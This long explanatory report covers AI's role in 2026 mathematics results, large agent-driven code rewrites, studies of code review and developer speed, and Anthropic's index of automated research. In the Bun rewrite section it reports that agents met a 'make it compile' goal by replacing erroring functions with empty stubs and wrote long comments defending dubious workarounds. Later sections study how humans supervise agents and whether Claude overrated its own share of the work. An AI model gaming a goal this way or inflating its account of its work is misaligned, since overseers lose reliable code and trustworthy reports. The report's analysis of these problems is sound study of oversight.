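To find out how often AI succeeds, we have to count its failures too. A team led by Google DeepMind used AI to screen 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site and reported results on 13. Most of the 13 (eight by Jiang and colleagues' count, nine by Quanta Magazine's) already had solutions in the literature. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems (2.5%) by itself, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

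OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 problems, and its catalogue listed 372 groups of results on October 12. Jiang and colleagues caution against dividing 372 by 4,000, because a group can contain several claims and OpenAI selected what to include. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers after finding that they shared a sign error.

First Proof, a test that mathematicians run with problems from their own research, gives a cleaner measure. For its third round, in October 2026, the contributors supplied ten problems whose solutions they had found but not published. Each AI system had 24 hours to work on all ten without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. A wrong proof could score below zero because somebody has to spend time reading it.

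A system called ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, called once per problem, passed seven for $36, and the other three systems passed four, three and none. Only four of ProofCouncil's answers got full marks for exposition, so van Doorn's kind of rewriting is still useful. These problems were easier to approach than open ones in one respect, because the contributors knew that each had a solution of at most twelve pages.

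### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that they do. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster. The fluid's speed grows without limit, but its total energy stays finite.

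The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The institute stated it in four versions, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how much the company's staff decided. On September 1, after hearing a rumor that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. They also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

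The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents to it from the other problems, gave them the Euler result and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the rest. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

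By this account, people chose the problem and directed the search, much as the head of a laboratory assigns researchers and tells one team what another has found. Alpöge, by contrast, had brought Claude a mathematical analogy. Still, many of the agents would have stayed on other problems if the staff had not decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

Lean checked the logic, but people still had to check the formal statement. The Clay institute said it would not rush its own evaluation or its decision about credit.

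### Where the ideas came from

The strategy behind the proof came largely from people. Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a solution that breaks down. But the combined force driving the fluid was no longer smooth. The remaining step was to keep it smooth, as the prize problem requires. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy and that OpenAI's paper cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

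Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been building on the same work. They had used Claude and Codex for nearly a year on related problems and had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained drafts. He made no accusation, but he says he got no answer about training, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

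OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The company says that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, while Bubeck says OpenAI's Euler proof is completely different.

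The similarity is weak evidence that ideas leaked, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. An independent audit of the training data would be better evidence than either side's statements. But nobody disputes that the rumor prompted OpenAI's effort. Hearing that someone has solved a famous problem is useful even without any details of the proof, because it suggests the problem is worth attempting now.

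### Two results with less human direction

In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a network, such as a set of towns that need roads. Simple methods have existed for a century, but they take more than twice as long when the number of possible roads doubles. Computer scientists had wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network and which doesn't rely on random choices. (A method that does rely on them dates from the 1990s.)

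Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three authors say GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The authors verified, simplified and clarified the algorithm. Their account is more believable than most because they could have claimed more of the credit themselves.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, the line through its poles stays where it is, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of the space in place. Claude constructed one that does not, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*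 (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

| | Navier–Stokes | Minimum spanning tree | Invariant subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Famous prize problem, picked by OpenAI's staff | Long-standing problem, taken up by the three authors | Decades-old problem, attempted within Anthropic |
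| Human part in the solution | Directing groups of agents, on top of a published human strategy | Minimal, by the authors' account | An internal model found the argument |
| Who checked it | Lean, with people checking the statement | The authors | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

Difficulty alone didn't determine how much of the work people did. Two companies and three academics worked in different ways, and each decided what to disclose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a paper that carries only Claude's name. But a five-page argument is short enough for specialists to read in full, so confirming that it is correct without trusting the company is much easier than it is for OpenAI's 166-page proof.

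As with the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had posed all three problems long ago and largely agreed that the answers would matter. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about AI's ability to solve problems, but almost none about whether it can find good ones.

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of AI use in research, from Level 0, with no AI, to Level 4, where an agent works for hours or days while a person steers and audits it. The Navier–Stokes effort was like Level 4 on a huge scale, while the spanning tree work seems to have involved less steering than that level assumes. Even at Level 4, the guide leaves researchers responsible for verifying the work, confirming that it is original and deciding whether to publish it. Lean can now do much of the verifying, but it doesn't check whether a result has already been published,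 as with the answer Erdős published in 1977.

### How people kept control while formalizing proofs

For *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), Collins, Frieder and colleagues asked mathematics students and researchers in late 2025 what they wanted AI to do in formalizing proofs. Of the 27 who gave usable answers, 19 wanted to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using AI to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep creative or strategic control, and four never wanted to use AI.

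The researchers also watched seven people formalize proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Each person had six problems, three to do alone and three with any tools they liked. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to AI raised the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50) but had no clear effect on the time taken. This was augmentation, but the researchers didn't test AI alone.

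Five of the seven participants did most of the formalizing themselves and used AI to complete lines or find results in Lean's library. They regularly rejected its suggestions. The sixth used one tool to suggest intermediate results, a second to fill in routine passages, and Claude to rewrite code in a different style. The seventh, who had limited experience with Lean and mathematics, let AI do nearly everything and got only one problem right.

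That participant's result doesn't show that delegating caused the failures, since inexperience could explain both the delegating and the failures. Checking each suggestion was also partly a way of coping with tools that often failed. Since then, AI systems have formalized proofs too quickly for anyone to approve every line. One formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Claude agents took eleven days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, a result proved in the 1990s, with only occasional high-level direction from people.

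People have kept more control over the larger decisions. Jiang and colleagues describe a project on the physics of many interacting particles in which a mathematician decided what the definitions should cover, how to break up the argument and which gaps in the library to deal with, while an AI agent wrote the Lean code. This is close to what most people in the survey had said they wanted, though wanting to make the strategic decisions doesn't show that they would make them better than an agent.

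### A master's thesis as a test

Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, wanted to know whether someone with an ordinary subscription could organize research with AI agents. He chose the problem from his thesis. In 2011 his supervisor had given him two papers and asked him to combine their techniques.

The problem concerns squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. For example, 30 is squarefree but 12 isn't, because it is divisible by 4. In the long run, about 81.1% of odd numbers and 40.5% of even numbers are squarefree. At those rates, we would expect 12.2 squarefree numbers among the first 15 odd numbers and 6.1 among the first 15 even numbers, and the actual counts are 12 and 7. In a thesis, Shepherd studied the typical size of the errors in such estimates when the numbers are spaced further apart, with gaps taken from a formula such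 as k² + 1, which gives 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on.

Shepherd thought this problem would suit AI because it had a definite target, relevant papers to read and known methods to adapt. His supervisor had already done most of the translation by choosing the problem and identifying the two techniques. Shepherd mainly wanted to learn how to organize an attempt and what would go wrong. His old thesis is online, so the problem is a poor test of whether AI can produce something original.

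Shepherd says his supervisor could probably have proved the result in a weekend. The supervisor left it to him so that he would learn the techniques. If an AI system had proved it in 2011, the theorem would have been the same, but Shepherd would have learned less. A student may have good reason to do work that AI can do faster, much as junior consultants may need to analyze cases themselves.

### What mathematicians want to keep

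Mathematicians disagree about which parts of research people should keep doing themselves, and some of their reasons depend on what AI can't yet do. Michael Freedman, who proved one version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in the 1980s, gives mostly practical advice in *Mathematicians* (2026). He suggests letting AI teach you everything it can about a problem and pushing it until it gets stuck. If AI solves the problem, he considers the problem too easy. He thinks people should work on the hardest problems and look for variants that allow some progress.

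Freedman published this on November 14 and named four suitable problems. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis six days later. On December 4, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). Two of Freedman's four examples had stayed open for less than three weeks after he named them. His advice to find useful variants may hold up better, since OpenAI's agents benefited from working on the Euler equations first. But OpenAI's staff assigned that problem because it was easier, and an AI system could learn to choose easier problems itself.

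Freedman also wants mathematicians to let AI companies train models on everything they type in a shared workspace, which would pass good ideas to others and record who had them. He accepts that people would sometimes get scooped. The German mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom are more cautious. Their paper *AI and Mathematical Research* (2026), last updated a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, calls for companies to protect unpublished research by default and train on it only with informed consent. This rule would allow Freedman's workspace for those who chose to join, and would have settled in advance what OpenAI could do with Buckmaster's drafts.

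Their paper holds that "not everything may be delegated" and that people must keep critical judgment and responsibility for the correctness of published results. This makes people answerable for results without requiring them to do all the checking. But a mathematician who signs off on a proof without understanding what was checked could end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect people to keep formulating questions and deciding which matter most, even if AI becomes so good at research that human help makes little difference. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too, but still expect people to do it, partly because one purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding, which a library of unread theorems would not do. They suggest that universities judge mathematicians more by talks, discussion and oral examinations,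 because a published proof no longer shows that its author understands it.

### Whether the right to choose means choosing well

Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that a theorem's importance comes from the value people give it, because all theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use. Mathematicians could once avoid discussing this openly because difficulty was a rough guide to importance. Now that machines can produce hard proofs on demand, he says, mathematicians have to decide what is worth doing, and they may change their minds as AI improves. He compares them to appraisers who cut the price of gold after someone invents alchemy.

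Braverman argues that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but that no machine can decide what matters to "us". Better models would not weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on people being more capable than AI. It supports human authority over the goals of mathematics, but doesn't show that people choose better problems. Braverman says explicitly that he isn't describing a contest with AI, even over who proposes good questions.

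The mother who needs care has a similar authority. She can decide that staying in her own home matters more to her than being safe, but a social worker may know better which arrangement would let her stay there longest. Choosing a mathematical problem also combines a decision about value with a prediction about where the work will lead, and the prediction can be wrong.

Mathematicians' predictions are sometimes wrong. In 1946 Erdős made a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane, and most mathematicians believed it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. People had been right that the first problem was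 worth solving, but probably wrong about which tools to try.

To test whether mathematicians or an AI system choose better questions, both could propose questions in the same field, and the same solver could work on all of them. Experts who didn't know where the questions came from would judge the results, and other researchers could check years later which ones had led to further work. The AI system might choose better questions, which would be compatible with Braverman's argument because people would still have set the standard.

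Braverman's "us" includes mathematicians who may want different problems solved, depending on whether they care most about understanding, competition or applications, and he leaves them to argue it out. But at OpenAI, the company's staff decided what 10,000 agents would work on. The Erdős problems became a popular test of AI partly because Bloom had collected them in one place. Alfes and colleagues warn that a problem's suitability for testing or marketing AI must not determine its scientific importance. Even if mathematicians keep the right to say which problems matter, they can have little influence over which ones get the most computing power.

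Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Van Doorn says current AI is far better at mathematics than he is, but he continues because he enjoys it. He compares himself to someone who plays the piano and doesn't want a machine to play it for them.

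## Software engineers directing and reviewing AI agents

Software has to reach users and keep working for them, whereas a mathematical proof is finished once it is correct. Software engineering therefore shows what happens after AI agents finish their part. Engineers can check much of the agents' work by running the code, and in 2026 some gave agents jobs that would once have taken a team a year.

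### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner, the engineer who later asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis with little more than encouragement, wrote the first version in a language called Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. In May 2026 he used Claude to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it.

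Sumner chose the problem himself. Bun had many crashes and memory leaks, partly because Zig programmers must free memory themselves, and it is easy to forget or to free the same memory twice. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of the remaining mistakes. The team had planned to keep Zig and enforce stricter coding rules, because a rewrite in Rust would have held up other work for a year. Sumner decided to spend a week testing whether Claude could do the rewrite instead.

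He then made two large decisions, and he describes everything else as tactics. First, the agents would port everything at once, because he had found in an earlier project that working in stages creates a lot of temporary code. Second, the new program would follow the old one almost line by line, even where this made for odd Rust, so that his team would recognize it and could tidy it up later.

To prepare, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit but Zig doesn't. Sumner read over the results and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

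At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code handed memory to other software to close later, but freed it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the other software would still be using that memory.

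When the agents had written all the code, none of it worked. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which became a list of jobs for the agents. Next they ran Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On May 14, eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun.

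### What Sumner did while the agents worked

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He tried to fix the process that produced bad code instead of fixing the code by hand. About two minutes into the main run, agents that shared files began to undo each other's unsaved work, so he had Claude ban the commands responsible.

Another problem came from how Sumner had stated a goal. He asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, which is easy to check, but some did this by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones that did nothing. Agents had also begun writing long comments to defend doubtful workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

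Sumner couldn't read all the code, because the final change added more than a million lines. He compared a lot of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped, and tried the program himself. Tests and Claude therefore did most of the checking, while he mainly made sure that their checks worked.

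It missed some regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke). Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a safety check in the old program also did some necessary work. Zig always runs such a check, but the agents used a kind that Rust leaves out of the finished version, so the necessary work was no longer done. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit.

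There was also more work to do after the port passed the tests. The developer Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun still had no full release in Rust on July 27, ten weeks after Sumner accepted the port. A test version was available, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had been using the port since June. Lockwood also found that the number of changes that Bun's bot had proposed and nobody had accepted or rejected rose from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475 on July 27. Some of these changes had nothing to do with the port, so the count doesn't measure the port's faults, but it shows that agents were proposing changes faster than the project was dealing with them.

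Sumner puts the AI bill at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Lockwood suspects that the full cost is much higher, because the bill leaves out testing and everything after May 14. There was no comparison group, so these are only estimates. Even if Sumner's time estimate is five times too high, the engineers would still have needed about seven person-months, so this was very probably augmentation. Nobody can say whether it was synergy, because Sumner chose not to try having Claude rewrite Bun on its own.

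### GitHub's rewrite, one component at a time

GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, took a more gradual approach when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), a senior engineer at Microsoft who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents." The details below come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) and *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026).

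| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Order of work | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

(The two sizes aren't directly comparable, because one is the old program and the other is the new one.)

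GitHub's engineers split the rewrite into 128 pull requests, proposed changes that other people can review before they become part of the program. They kept the product running throughout and shipped 135 releases. If a new component failed, they could look for the cause in one recent change. Sumner had no working program until nearly everything was in place, but he avoided building temporary connections between old and new code.

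GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents." *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) describes this as true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that let programs in other languages use it. Toub estimates that he spent about three weeks of his time on the project, roughly a fifth of its duration.

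People reviewed the pull requests, but these averaged more than 6,000 lines of new code. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. As with Bun, the engineers had to rely heavily on automated tests.

### Why a rewrite suits delegation

Engineer's Codex argues that agents are especially good at rewrites because the existing program serves as a specification. Engineers can run the old version to see what the new one should do in a given situation. Bun had a further advantage because its tests were written in TypeScript and could check the Zig and Rust versions in the same way.

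Most of the problem was therefore framed before Claude started. The new program had to behave like the old one, success meant passing the same tests, and the agents could ignore whether the Rust was elegant. The translation was also unusually literal, since Sumner and Claude could list Zig patterns and their Rust equivalents. Nobody had a ready method for organizing 64 agents, and Sumner put most of his effort into that.

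A new product has no such specification. Someone has to decide whether a feature should exist, where it should go on the screen and how it should feel to use, and they often find out only by trying it. A rewrite is like asking a new care agency to copy a rota that already works. The siblings arranging their mother's care don't have a rota yet, so their difficulty is closer to that of building a new product.

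Even a rewrite involves some framing, because an old program does things that nobody wrote down or tested. According to Engineer's Codex, agents miss this hidden behavior, and Bun's regressions are examples. The old program can also be wrong. Bun's agents copied a small counting error from the Zig code. The error was harmless until the temporary number described above lowered the limit on file names, after which the program could reach the error and crash.

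### More code, but not as many more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI affects programmers' ordinary output. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of when they used AI tools. They used a matched event study, which pairs developers who start using a tool with similar developers who don't, and compares how each group's activity changes around the date of adoption.

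Researchers studied three generations of AI coding tools: tools that suggest the next few words of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work by themselves. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. But MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

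The economists' explanation is that people are the weak link. AI writes code faster, but people still have to do other work before a release, and they haven't sped up as much. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists usually use for this, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, output depends on the AI's work A and the human's work H as follows:

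output = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24, and no further increase in A can raise it above 1.26. If H also doubles, output rises to 2.27. If this is roughly how software gets made, a company with fast agents would gain much more by taking work off its people than by making the agents even faster.

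People still review code, which may help explain the gap between commits and releases, but there are other possible reasons. Developers who use agents may commit smaller changes more often, which would raise the number of commits without producing more software. Each release may also contain more changes than before. Some of the extra code may go into experiments or internal tools not meant for release, and some releases may come later. Matching also can't completely rule out that developers started using AI just as they began a busy project.

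Human bottlenecks explain even less about what happens after a release. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that developers released somewhat more new apps, but app use didn't increase. Reviewers couldn't have limited use, because the apps had already been released. The new apps may not have been very good, or people may not have had more time for apps. In either case, someone would have to choose better problems, because writing or reviewing code faster wouldn't help.

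### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examined review more closely by following 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of all pull requests.

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

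The number of pull requests without human review grew even more than these percentages did, because the total also rose. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. Later there were 310, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before. Even when a person reviewed the code, the review was often brief. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

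Reviewers still scrutinized AI's code after the order, however. Pull requests written by AI received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, which suggests that reviewers looked harder at some of them and approved others with little scrutiny. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some pull requests automatically. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, who had not become faster.

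The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence that quality held up. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem and consider it serious enough to undo, so this measure would miss a design that makes the program harder to change next year. The doubling of pull requests is also harder to interpret because the company ordered it, and developers can meet such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The study followed one company and did not compare it with a similar company that gave no such order, so other changes over the same period could also have contributed.

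Two studies of public code suggest that light review is common elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds of these came from people who were not code owners. Their pull requests were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though core members know the code best.

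The second, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers 224 organizations that publish AI software. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI received a review from another person, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis accounted for who had contributed the code, so AI's code may get less review mainly because of who submits it. "Fleet operators", the heaviest users of agents, already worked with less review than others in early 2024, before they had such agents, and their rate then fell from about 50% to below 30%.

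### METR's trials with experienced developers

Most of these studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, or the same people before and after they started using it. A randomized trial can keep other differences from skewing the comparison. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran one between February and June 2025. Experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

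In early 2025, tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

The tools have changed so much since then that the 19% figure is now mostly of historical interest. The misjudgment may last longer, because developers never see how long the same task would have taken the other way. The misjudgment is also a reason for some caution about Sumner's and Toub's estimates, though an error of this size would hardly change them.

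In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

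METR considers the newer numbers unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time.

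Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR told them not to use AI. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, and trials in which it sets the tasks. But METR would then be choosing the tasks and doing some of the framing, which the first trial left to the developers.

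### Approving actions and interrupting agents

A developer who does other things while an agent works has to decide how closely to watch it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, which can ask for permission before actions such as editing a file or running a command. Users can also switch on automatic approval.

New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

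Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Sumner, like the experienced users, let the agents make thousands of commits without approving each one. When they began undoing each other's work, he noticed within minutes and changed the rules.

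The figures fit this explanation but can't show that experienced users supervise better. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 15 of every 100 turns. One user interrupts nine times, always because of a mistake, and misses the other six. Another interrupts nine times to change the wording of a message and misses all 15. Both interrupt in 9% of turns, so to tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know how many mistakes each user had a chance to catch.

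People who found the tool unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced users. Those who stayed may give it easier or safer tasks, for which automatic approval is reasonable. But approving each action individually isn't necessarily careful supervision. Someone who has clicked "yes" 40 times in an afternoon may not read the next request, much as the reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved more and more code without comment.

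Experienced users check fewer actions before they happen. Whether this makes their supervision worse depends on how soon they would notice a mistake and whether they could undo it. If the agent is rewriting a program that has a million automated checks, a mistake will often show up in the next test run, and reading every command would add little. If the agent can delete customers' records or send payments, the user may interrupt too late, so it makes sense to require approval before those actions even if everything else runs automatically.

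The agent can also do some of the supervising by recognizing when it needs help. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognizes its uncertainty, but Bun's agents filled the program with empty functions without asking first.

A better test would plant known mistakes in agents' work and measure how many new and experienced users catch, how quickly, and how much damage the agent does first. Researchers could randomly assign users either to approve every action or to let the agent work and interrupt when needed, so that experience and choice of task don't bias the comparison. They could then repeat the test with more agents per person, since someone who can follow one agent closely may not be able to follow ten, let alone the thousands that some AI laboratories run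 at once.

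## AI research laboratories: the work AI leads and the work people supervise

Companies that develop AI also use it in the research behind their next models. Their staff write a lot of software, come up with ideas, design and run experiments, and interpret the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat these as the main stages of AI research and development (R&D). They suggest that as AI takes over more stages, people may spend more time checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly.

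Outsiders have had little way to tell how far this has gone. The evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Anthropic released some of this evidence in September 2026 and said it would do so regularly.

### Anthropic's index of who leads the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then rated the work on a scale of automation levels from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The levels in between range from limited help to work that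 Claude leads while people supervise.

Suppose a training run slows down overnight. At a low level, an engineer finds the cause herself and asks Claude only what an error message means. In a collaboration, they go through the records together and she decides which possible cause to test. If Claude leads, it notices the slowdown, tests the possible causes and writes a repair, which she approves. At AL5, Claude would make the repair without anyone's approval.

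In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic, up from under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. More than 90% was at least collaborative, so people and Claude collaborated on more than 64% without Claude leading, and people did less than 10% alone or with limited help. The increase in Claude's share took six months, while in chess the advantage of adding a person faded over about a decade.

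*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection of this trend by Benjamin Todd, who estimates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) The February and August figures alone can't support a precise date. If we take the February figure as 1% and draw a straight line through the two figures, Claude would lead 51% of the work in February 2027. With an S-shaped curve, which is how new technologies often spread, it would lead 92%. Growth could also slow if the remaining work is harder to hand over.

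The index records who did the work but not its quality, so it can't show augmentation or synergy. A category that includes many tasks may also affect the next model less than one decision about what to train it on.

### When a model rates its own share

Claude rated work in which it had taken part, so it might have overrated its own contribution, as people often do. Even an impartial rater could make the same mistake if it relied on written records, because these contain everything Claude wrote but not what researchers worked out in their heads.

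The error from Claude rating its own role could be large. If Claude led 18% of the work but wrongly rated itself the leader on one in ten of the other tasks, the result would be about 26% (18% plus 8.2%). A bigger sample wouldn't reduce this error, since Claude would make the same mistakes on the new tasks. With 15,000 tasks, the error from sampling alone is probably small.

The February figure limits how large this kind of error could be, however. If Claude had wrongly claimed one task in ten that month, the result would have been around 10%, but it was under 1%. If the same model rated both months by the same rules, a constant bias of that size is impossible. The bias might have grown, perhaps because February had few close calls and August had many. The rise from almost nothing is therefore easier to believe than the exact figure of 26%.

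Anthropic could test the ratings by asking researchers to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. The researchers' ratings would have faults too. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticized a survey that Anthropic had used to assess whether its models could automate research. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

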